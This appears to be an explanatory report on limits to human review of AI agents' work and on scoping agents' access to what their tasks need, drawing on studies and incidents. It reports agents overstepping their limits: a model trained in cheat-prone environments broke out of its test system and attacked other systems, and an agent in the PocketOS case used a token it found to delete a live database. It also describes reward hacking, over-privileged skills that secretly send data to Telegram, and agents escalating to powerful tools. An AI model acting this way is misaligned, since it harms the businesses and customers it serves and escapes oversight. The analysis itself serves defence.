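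Review also teaches people how the product works. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 62% of developers agreed that review now offers fewer chances to mentor colleagues. That could matter when something breaks and nobody on the team understands the code.

These studies provide strong evidence that reviewers are stretched, but weak evidence that customers have already suffered for it, because none of them links less thorough review to a failure in production.

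### Anthropic's training environments

AI laboratories face the same problem when they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives scores that shape its later behaviour. Each task has an environment, made up of a simulated setting and the software that scores the model. If the environment has a flaw, the model may learn that cheating raises its score, or it may face a task that it can't complete without cheating.

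Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on every flag, and flaws appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company also found that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide its thinking.

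In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and each environment's owners tested and repaired it. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from rewarding cheating to being broken. A flagged environment could return to training only after someone had fixed it and it had passed a new certification.

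Anthropic found that some of these flaws had been correctly flagged, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the affected environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This was under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias. Anthropic hasn't published how often this happened or why, but a long queue with many false alarms would make reviewers more likely to dismiss correct flags.

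The dismissed flags also show that the "share caught" in the formula can depend on both how many flawed environments the monitors flag and how many of those flags reviewers uphold. If monitors flag 90% of flawed environments and reviewers uphold 70% of the correct flags, to invent some figures again, the process catches 63%. Even if the monitors flagged every flawed environment, it would catch only 70%. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise.

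A flawed training environment can do more harm than a flawed line of code, because the model may apply what it learns there to other work. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its test system and attacked other systems to complete its task. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. The company suspects, but hasn't established, that flaws it missed contributed to incidents disclosed in July 2026, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computers.

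### Fewer prompts, for actions that can't be undone

If people can read only a few approval prompts properly, the agent should ask about the few actions that matter most. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the wider system in which the agent ran. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most prompts would be unnecessary if agents asked only about irreversible actions.

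Companies can already remove many approval prompts with a sandbox, a closed-off area where an agent may act freely because it can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cuts prompts by 84%. In an example from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Sandboxing works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

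The main weakness of showing fewer approval prompts is that the remaining ones may still not be informative. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before repeated prompts had tired them. People would probably do much better only if prompts stated the consequence, such as "deletes 2,600 customer records, no backup exists". *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, recommends making it clearer whether an action can be undone, but it didn't test whether this improves decisions. The software would also have to determine whether an action is reversible, and deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists.

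Letting users set rules in advance is a less promising way to reduce approval prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, users' own rules blocked fewer of these actions than either approving each action individually or leaving the decision to a model. People had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

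### Automated first review

Software can read every change, and of these remedies, automated review has the strongest evidence. In the experiment with planted commands, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also re-examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen the mode themselves and may have used each for different work.

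Auto mode did less well on actions that looked like reasonable problem-solving. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic warned that auto mode could be less safe than manual review for someone who already checks every action carefully.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of automated code review, a system that has reviewed over 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into the product. It applies fixed rules, then a score for how likely a change is to cause an incident, then a language model that reads the code. Meta reverted these changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta had selected them because they looked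 safe, so both rates would have been lower even if the automated review had caught nothing.

The risk score may be the more useful part for a company short of reviewers. In Meta's example, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. For the invented team, that would mean 100 careful reviews a month, which would take 25 hours and leave the other 40% of dangerous changes to the software.

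AI reviewers can approve code even after identifying a defect in it. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested them on plausible but wrong code. In one setting, Anthropic's small model Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. A team that looks only at whether the software approved a change would miss the warnings in the review text. Developers also tune these tools to raise fewer false alarms, so that people don't ignore them. OpenAI, which automatically reviews every pull request inside the company, accepts that its reviewer will find somewhat fewer defects as a result. That seems reasonable given what happened to valid flags at Anthropic, but it leaves more defects for people to find.

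### Smaller changes

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises research showing that reviewers have more trouble finding defects when a change mixes unrelated tasks, because the irrelevant parts distract them from the critical ones. But changes are getting larger. The median pull request at the company with the doubling target grew from 35 lines to 61, and at Meta the amount of code per human-submitted change roughly doubled in a year.

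Splitting work into small changes makes more work for reviewers, because ten changes need ten reviews and each reviewer has to work out the context again. A fault may also lie in how two changes interact, and a reviewer who reads only one of them won't see it. If managers count completed changes, as that company did, staff can meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller changes, although the growing size of changes there suggests that they didn't.

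### Caps on volume

The most direct approach is a cap that stops agents from producing more than people can check. Meta limits each type of automated task to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, and types with a good safety record get the higher limits. Adams and colleagues say this is meant to keep any one source from flooding the queue, but they don't report what effect the limits had. Anthropic's month-long freeze was effectively a cap of zero. It gave staff time to find flaws in environments already in use, but the rebuilt review process may have helped as much as the pause.

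The main weakness of a cap is that it limits output. A team with 50 hours for review and 15 minutes per change would have to stop at 200 changes, which is what it produced before it had agents. Few companies would accept that limit for all their work. They could apply the cap only to changes that need a human reader and let software handle the rest, but then deciding which changes need a human would require the most care. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to set targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output.

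## How agents come to hold more access than their tasks need

Reviews and approvals affect how many of an agent's mistakes get through, but the damage each mistake does depends mostly on what the agent can access. An agent that misreads an instruction can stop a business from trading if it has credentials for the live database, whereas the same mistake on a test copy wastes a few hours of someone's time. Few companies set out to give an agent those credentials, and it usually gets them because somebody took a shortcut to save time.

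### Five routes to an overbroad grant

The easiest shortcut is to let the agent use its user's access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes agents that act on a user's behalf from agents that have their own identity. The first kind needs almost no setup because it runs while the employee is logged in. But it then has the access the employee needs for their whole job, even though it is doing only one task.

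One example is a coding agent connected to GitHub, where many companies keep their code in project folders called repositories. One common type of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. GitHub also offers a narrower token that would limit the agent to reading that repository. But the next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A user who has to make a new token each time will soon want one that covers everything.

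Developers also widen access to get past permission errors. Suppose a developer is building a prototype that needs 12 permissions, and she starts with none. The first run fails because the agent can't read a table, so she adds that permission, and the second run fails at the next step. She can keep adding permissions one at a time, perhaps waiting for another team each time, or she can grant administrator rights once and finish the same day. Dark Reading's *Cloud apps still demand way more privileges than they use* describes the usual motive: people request everything a program might ever use so that they don't have to ask again. Adding permissions one at a time is harder with agents because they may take different steps on each run, so permissions that were sufficient for one run can be insufficient for the next, even when the task is the same.

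A token made for one job often gets used for several, because a programmer who needs a credential for a new script reuses an old one that works. The token then needs every permission that any of those uses requires, and every program that uses it gets all of them. Removing permissions later is risky because nobody knows which program would stop working.

An agent can also gain access that nobody gave it. Programmers leave tokens in configuration files and old scripts, and an agent that can read files and run commands can find one and use it. The system that receives the request can check only that the token is valid. Parkinson and colleagues therefore define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause to happen, including with any credential it can reach. A company that lists only the roles it assigned to its agents will underestimate what they can do.

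Access granted for a trial tends to outlast it. The developer moves to another project, and nobody wants to remove a role that something might still depend on. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) gives an idea of how common this is among human users and older software. More than 60% of the accounts it covered had used none of their permissions for 90 days. Among accounts belonging to programs and machines, the figure was over 80%, twice the share in 2021. Microsoft didn't count how many of these accounts began as trials, and some may do a job once a year. Any person or agent that finds the key to one of these accounts can still use it.

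### Why excess access lasts

If an agent has too little access, its test run fails, and the team adds permissions until it succeeds. A successful run doesn't show whether the agent has more access than it needs, so this trial and error adds permissions without removing any. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a mistake which allows access may go unnoticed in normal use.

Excess access shows up only after harm, and the harm can be a long time coming. Suppose a company runs an agent 500 times a year, and once in every 2,000 runs it makes a destructive error, such as deleting the wrong database. That gives 0.25 errors a year, or one every four years. The yearly cost then depends on the blast radius:

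expected loss = runs a year × chance of a destructive error per run × cost of the error

All the figures in the table are invented except the effect of the approval prompt. That figure is from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

| What the agent can reach | Errors a year | Cost per error | Expected loss a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A test copy only | 0.25 | £2,000 | £500 |
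| The live system | 0.25 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| The live system, with an approval prompt | 0.216 | £400,000 | £86,400 |
| The live system, with a backup that limits the damage | 0.25 | £20,000 | £5,000 |

The agent is equally reliable in the first two rows, but access to the live system makes its mistakes 200 times as expensive. To save as much by improving the agent as by removing that access, the company would need one that made a destructive error only once in 400,000 runs. The backup helps much more than the approval prompt, which barely helps at all, but only with damage that a restored copy can repair. It can't undo a leak, such as the agent emailing the customer list to a stranger.

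The calculation assumes that every destructive error hits the most valuable thing the agent can reach. If only one in ten hit the live system and the rest cost £2,000 each, the expected loss would be £10,450 a year, still about 21 times the loss with a test copy alone. The calculation also assumes that the agent can do its job on a test copy. The invoice agent can't, so its owner would have to compare a role that can edit three fields with one that can cancel anything.

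The person who grants wide access rarely regrets it, because on the same figures this agent has a 78% chance of getting through a year without a destructive error and a 61% chance of getting through two. During that time, the wide role looks like a sensible way to save an afternoon. Whoever sets up a narrow role loses that afternoon and then gets the complaints whenever the role blocks something, while the loss from a wide role will probably fall on another department. But a company with 40 such agents should expect ten destructive errors a year, so it has good reason to insist on narrow roles even if no single team does.

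### How much access goes unused

People writing about agents and least privilege, including Parkinson and colleagues, often cite two findings from studies of people and older software rather than agents. One is that accounts on cloud services use only 1% of their permissions. The other is that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed.

The 1% comes from the same Microsoft report as the figures on inactive accounts. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments covering its own cloud service, Amazon's and Google's, which together offer over 40,000 permissions. Other counts are also low. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of accounts used less than 5% of their permissions, and Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share used at 2%, based on 209 million accounts.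 Permiso, a security company, reported 5.3% for 2022, according to Dark Reading. Microsoft benefits from alarming numbers because it sells a tool for trimming permissions, which it advertises in the 2023 report.

The low percentages are believable, but they make the problem look worse than it is. More than half of the accounts were "super admins", which hold every permission on every resource. An administrator with a varied job might regularly use 400 permissions, and that would still be only 1% of 40,000. Inactive accounts also lower the average. If 60% of accounts used nothing and the average was 1%, the active ones averaged 2.5%. The share of super admins is more worrying, because a mistake by any of them could affect every resource.

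*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) covers 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories active between 2019 and July 2021. A workflow is a script that runs automatically, for example to test the code whenever a programmer submits a change. GitHub let every workflow change the code in its repository unless the developer added a setting to restrict it. Only 900 workflows (0.2%) used that setting, and 62% of those were limited to read-only access.

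The 99.8% is therefore the share of workflows whose developers left the default unchanged. The researchers counted all of these workflows as over-privileged because most testing and release work doesn't require changing the code, but they didn't check what each workflow needed. Some probably did need write access, especially since the researchers found repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's automated account, which favours workflows that act on the repository.

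The study is better evidence of how defaults affect access. GitLab, a rival service, let workflows write to a hosted project's code only if a developer had set up a key for that purpose. Developers who never think about permissions therefore end up with narrow access on GitLab and broad access on the other service. Agents in many companies will probably also have whatever access the supplier's standard setup provides.

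### Skills that go beyond the request

Studies of agents have instead measured how often agents use the access they already have to do more than the task requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that let an agent do a new job. Staff can download skills from public marketplaces, much as they would an app.

One skill, "deep-work", records a person's working sessions and charts them. If a user asks for the last seven days, the agent only needs to read local records and draw the chart. But the skill also includes instructions to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect network settings and the history of commands typed on the computer. The user sees the chart and may never learn about the other actions.

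The researchers gathered 110,046 skills and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and broken packages. Their software mapped the actions in each skill and found 8,328 skills with at least one suspicious action, meaning one that didn't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose. It then wrote realistic user requests and ran the skill twice on each, with and without the suspicious action. An action counted as over-privileged if a language model judged that the user's request hadn't authorised it or that the task still succeeded without it. By this test, 6,590 skills were over-privileged, just under 10% of the 68,312.

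People checked a sample of 300 flagged skills and agreed with the software about 94% of the time, which would bring the number down to around 6,200. But in an earlier test on 200 hand-labelled skills, the software wrongly flagged six of the 100 harmless ones. At that rate, it would have produced about 3,700 false alarms across the marketplaces. The check of flagged skills is more direct evidence, and the harmless skills in the earlier test may have been unusually hard to judge.

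In 84% of the over-privileged skills, the problem was at least partly in the plain-language instructions, so a company that scans only the scripts would miss most of them. Slightly more than half of these skills ran commands or other operations that the task didn't need, while the others collected or sent too much data. The 6,590 skills come from both careless and malicious developers, and the researchers didn't separate the two. They also counted each skill once, however many people used it.

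A skill can only misuse access that the agent has. If the agent running "deep-work" couldn't read the command history or connect to Telegram, the extra instructions would fail. Agents also use more access than they need without any skill telling them to. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

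### Amazon: a role wider than the engineers expected

In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer in one of Amazon's 39 geographic cloud regions. Customers use the tool to track their cloud spending. Amazon and the Financial Times agree on these facts but disagree on most others about the incident.

The newspaper relied on four unnamed people. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. In its public reply, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its length or mention a deletion. It attributed the problem to a misconfigured role, said no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and denied the newspaper's report of a second incident at AWS.

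The excess access is the best-supported part of the story because Amazon admits it. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) reports Amazon's explanation that the agent had broader permissions than the engineers expected. The people who started the agent therefore didn't know how much damage it could do. Amazon argues that someone using the same role could have caused the same trouble with any other tool or by hand, and calls the incident user error, which others dispute.

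It is less clear whether anyone had a chance to stop the agent. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention. Both accounts could be true if someone had approved a broad request or turned the prompts off. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

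Neither side mentions backups. If the agent did delete an environment that engineers could rebuild, the main harm was the time it took to rebuild, and backups would have mattered less than they do when an agent deletes customers' data.

### PocketOS: a token for web addresses that could delete a database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database. The founder and the hosting provider, Railway, have both published accounts. Each has an interest in the outcome, since the founder had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his account, and Railway wants developers to use agents on its service.

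In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searching for a token that would allow the deletion and finding one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be right, but a model's later explanation isn't a reliable record of why it acted.

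Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume with it, but Railway and Crane disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach a service. He says that nothing warned him it could also delete data, and that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, some restricted to a single project or environment, and that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" gave the token more access than the work required.

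Railway's list of tokens contradicts what Crane said about environments, but he may be right about operations. Apart from a login system meant for outside apps, Railway's tokens differ in which projects they reach, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any that permit only certain actions. PocketOS's web addresses presumably belonged to its production environment, so even the narrowest token that could manage them might also have been able to delete the database. It would have been safer to keep the token off any machine where an agent worked. PocketOS never meant the agent to have it, so even a careful review of the agent's assigned permissions wouldn't have revealed the danger.

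The agent's access let it delete the volume, and the deletion took effect at once because the agent used Railway's API, the channel through which programs send commands. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. Crane complains that the API didn't even ask the sender to type "DELETE". That step alone might not have helped much, because an agent can type the word as easily as a person can, and Crane himself asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete. Railway has now added the 48-hour delay to its API, which gives people time to reverse a deletion whether a person or an agent requested it.

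According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too. His most recent usable copy was three months old. On the Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

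Railway eventually recovered all of the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Accounts based on Crane's post alone therefore overstate the permanent loss. But a backup that the customer can't see and the provider can't promise to restore is little help to a business with people queuing at the counter on a Saturday morning.

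### A Swedish television series: human error, according to the broadcaster

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series, weeks before its premiere. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly "let an AI agent into the server". English-language outlets quickly picked up the story, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

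Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated the deletion and found that human error had caused it, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director also said that a backup had failed. TV4 was investigating its own programme and may have preferred a dull explanation to an embarrassing one. Still, its finding is more specific than the original claim that AI was responsible, so the case shouldn't count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears.

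The two versions differ on who or what deleted the edit, but in both, somebody or something had enough access to the server to remove a whole season. The failed backup would have made the loss just as serious either way. TV4 still has the raw footage, so editors can cut the series again, and it has moved the premiere from November to 2027. Aftonbladet put the lost editing at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026).

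## Ways to limit an agent to what its task needs

Companies grant access by job role because granting it task by task would take people too much time. Suppose a billing clerk does 30 different tasks a day, and an administrator needs five minutes to set up and remove the access for each. The administrator would spend two and a half hours a day on one clerk. A role covers all 30 tasks at once, so the clerk always holds access that the current task doesn't need.

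An agent's task usually arrives as text that software can read. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that this makes it practical to set permissions for each task, because a program can work out the necessary permissions in a fraction of a second. This approach matters most for general-purpose agents, whose next task could be almost anything. An invoice agent that does the same job every Monday could use one narrow role all year, which the billing system's administrator could build in an afternoon.

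### Five levels at which to narrow access

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Level | What the company decides | Rule for the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | It can read and correct invoices, but has no tool for cancelling, refunding or exporting |
| Step | Whether this step needs the tool | It can correct an invoice only after finding a specific fault in it |
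| Arguments | Which records and values it may use | It can edit three fields, on invoices in this week's queue, up to 100 per run |
| Data | How much information comes back | It sees the invoice and purchase order, but not the customer's discount |
| Sub-agents | What a helper agent inherits | A helper that looks up tax numbers gets the company's name and a public register, but no billing credential |

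Without a cancel tool, the agent could still have written a wrong tax number into 2,600 invoices, but the limit on arguments would have stopped it after 100. Under the data rule, the billing system never sends the agent large customers' discounts, so the agent can't reveal them to a clerk who asks.

Services often check which tool an agent is calling but not the arguments it passes. Under OAuth, a common standard for letting an app act on someone's account, a user who wants to send Bob $100 has to let the agent make any transfer. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose that each service work out the exact call to expect from the task's text. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a transfer to Citi of that balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase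 accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101.

The system accepted every call in 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls that researchers had altered, for example by changing the recipient. But the researchers assumed that tasks were unambiguous, that users had read them carefully, and that every service had a language model to interpret them. An instruction to "resolve all failed invoices" gives the billing system no formula to check calls against.

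The last level matters because agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different access. Under such a policy, the helper that looks up tax numbers would get all of the invoice agent's access.

Agents are also poor at deciding what access their sub-agents need. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models manage sub-agents in 41 simulated work scenarios. When a model gave a sub-agent access to files, the study measured what share of them the sub-agent used. The best model averaged 49%. Sub-agents may open files they don't need, so the share they needed may be even lower.

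Training can help a model limit what its sub-agents can access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained on step-by-step work in which each sub-agent received only the tools and files its step required. For this model, the share of granted files that sub-agents used on the ClawArena-Team scenarios rose from 35% to 60%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 45% to 57%.

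### Measures that don't depend on the task

Some of the most useful limits don't require analysing individual tasks. The first is to use separate accounts for test and live systems, and to keep live credentials off any machine where a test agent works. A separate account alone wouldn't have protected PocketOS, whose agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that gave access to production. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route.

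New agents should also start with read-only access, or none. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 designing systems so that "the default situation is lack of access", and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that coding agents reverse this by inheriting all of their user's access. Developers rarely narrow a permissive default afterwards, as the GitHub workflows showed.

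Expiry dates keep access from outlasting a trial. GitHub can issue tokens that last one hour and are limited to named repositories and permissions. If the invoice agent runs for two hours a week and its credential expires afterwards, a forgotten copy works for about 1% of the week. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can outlast its task or expire halfway through, so choosing the time limit takes some care.

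Expiry also can't undo anything the agent did while the token worked, so the company needs ways to reverse mistakes. Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, works if someone notices in time and the agent can't shorten it. It doesn't help when the agent overwrites good data with bad.

Backups also protect against overwriting, provided the agent's credential can't reach them. The company can store them under a separate account and let the agent's system add new copies but never change or delete old ones. It also has to practise restoring them, because a backup can fail without anyone noticing. If the company makes one copy each night, an accident at 5 p.m. still destroys most of a day's work.

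### Access that follows the task

For agents with varied work, a company can compute permissions for each task. The steps below combine Noyan's design with the kind of short-lived credentials that Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes.

1. An employee assigns a task, such as "Correct this week's failed invoices".
2. A permission service, which runs separately from the agent, looks up the most that the employee's role allows. This is the role's ceiling.
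3. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories, reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. The service keeps those that are also within the ceiling.
4. Rules based on company policy remove dangerous combinations, such as reading the customer database and sending requests to outside websites.
5. The service issues a short-lived credential with the remaining permissions.
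6. The billing system checks each of the agent's requests against the credential and refuses any that it doesn't cover.
7. The service withdraws the credential when the task ends.

The agent takes no part in choosing its permissions, so it can't widen them by making a mistake later. But anyone who can change the task's text can mislead the classifier. The ceiling and the policy rules provide some protection because they don't depend on that text.

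Permissions can also become outdated while the agent works. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 now-fixed security flaws in three agent products. In 12, an approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. For instance, if a customer disputes an invoice after the agent has read it, a correction that was appropriate before the dispute may not be appropriate now. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes checking authorisation again at the moment a change takes effect.

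### The September 2026 evaluation

Noyan tested the classifier on invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Noyan had published 600 of these tasks earlier, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, with each task labelled with the fewest of 15 permissions it needs. Human reviewers checked 60 of them and agreed almost completely with the labels, though this agreement was measured after they had settled their disagreements.

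Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given six examples, and a simple statistical method based on word frequencies. All three predicted permissions for the remaining 100 tasks.

| Classifier | Tasks given an unnecessary permission | Tasks refused a necessary permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
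| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

Before the test, Noyan decided that a usable system must refuse a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants must be necessary. No version met both conditions. Because the test had only 100 tasks, the true refusal rate for RoBERTa-large could plausibly be from 14% to 30%.

The more prominent result is about security. Noyan gave riskier permissions more weight and compared each system with an agent that holds all 15. Role ceilings alone removed 28% of the weighted access, while ceilings and the classifier together removed 84%. But the measure also counts removing permissions that tasks needed, so an agent with no access would score 100%. Noyan's other figures imply that a system that gave each task exactly what it needed would score 86% at most. At the settings that produced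 the 84% figure, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

The policy rules made no difference when the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules reduced the ceilings of three departments by 12% to 14% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. One rule removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files, even if its task involved only one of the two. Noyan suggests applying such rules only once an agent tries to use both, which should avoid nearly all of these refusals, but hasn't tested this.

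The company may gain more by splitting the permission to read the database than by improving the classifier. That single permission accounted for about a third of the remaining excess risk, because it covers harmless records as well as sensitive ones. With two permissions, the classifier could grant access to the harmless records without exposing the sensitive ones.

The evaluation doesn't show how well this would work in a real company. The tasks were synthetic, none was malicious, and no agent tried to carry them out. The same six departments appeared in training and testing, so the classifier may do worse when a company adds a new one.

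### Agents that set or choose their own permissions

Instead of using the separate classifier, a company could ask the agent what access it needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested this by having models write a policy for each of 120 realistic tasks, stating which files an agent could read, change or run. Leading models often left out access the task required and granted access it didn't require. More reasoning time didn't fix this, but made each model more consistent in the kind of error it made.

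Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task to list everything it might need, then reviewed each item. This made attacks less successful for every model tested, and raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict.

An easier approach is to show agents how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with eight models and 544 simulated tasks. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager. It could use three ordinary tools, such as the standard personnel form, or three powerful ones, such as editing the database directly. Any of the six could do the job, but each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error on the first try and worked on the second.

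In some runs, each tool's description ended with a label such as "administer, cost 8/10". In others, the agent had instructions to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. The results below are for Qwen3.5-397B, the model on which the labels had the largest effect.

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
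| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the first figure but barely changed the last. The agent usually tried the other ordinary tools, saw each fail once, and then used a powerful one anyway. Labels in the same format that gave the tool's response time didn't reduce the use of powerful tools for any model, so the information itself did have an effect.

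Combining the instruction with the labels wasn't best for every model. GPT-5.2 finished 69% of tasks without a powerful tool when it had only the instruction, and 66% when it also had the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 30% to 20%, largely because it tended to stop and report the errors, which the researchers counted as not finishing. An employer might prefer an error report to a direct edit of the database.

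Temporary errors caused most of the escalation to powerful tools in the two smaller Qwen models. When every tool worked first time, these models used a powerful one in only 6% to 8% of tasks. The researchers did not test the other models prone to escalate without errors. A company may therefore benefit more from making ordinary tools reliable, or from software that retries them automatically, than from labels. The experiment used simulated tools and one run per condition. Its labels also separated ordinary from powerful tools perfectly, which a company's own labels might not.

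### Elastic least privilege

Visible costs are one part of a larger proposal by Parkinson and colleagues called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum its owner has set. Borrowed permissions use up a budget that refills gradually. When the budget is empty, the agent loses everything it has borrowed.

cost per minute = risk factor × total weight of borrowed permissions

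In the paper's example, read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3 and admin permission 9. The risk factor depends on how many of three things the agent has combined in a session: untrusted content, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. It is 1.5 for one and 3 for two. The system refuses any request that would combine all three, whatever the budget.

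Suppose an agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted, and has to repair some public code. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. If the agent also borrows permission to change the code, it has combined two of the three things, so the rate rises to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 with a surcharge for repeated requests. An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for another six uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start.

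These numbers come from an illustrative simulation, and nobody has shown that agents would economise this way. The October experiment showed agents the costs but didn't charge them, so it tested only part of the idea.

A budget also limits how long an agent has access, but not how much harm it can do in that time. In the example, the invoice agent has write access for 20 minutes, which could be long enough to cancel 2,600 invoices. Parkinson and colleagues accept this, and would either forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

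### What restrictions cost

Strict limits also stop agents from completing legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full control of a test computer and then under a strict policy that limited network access, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights.

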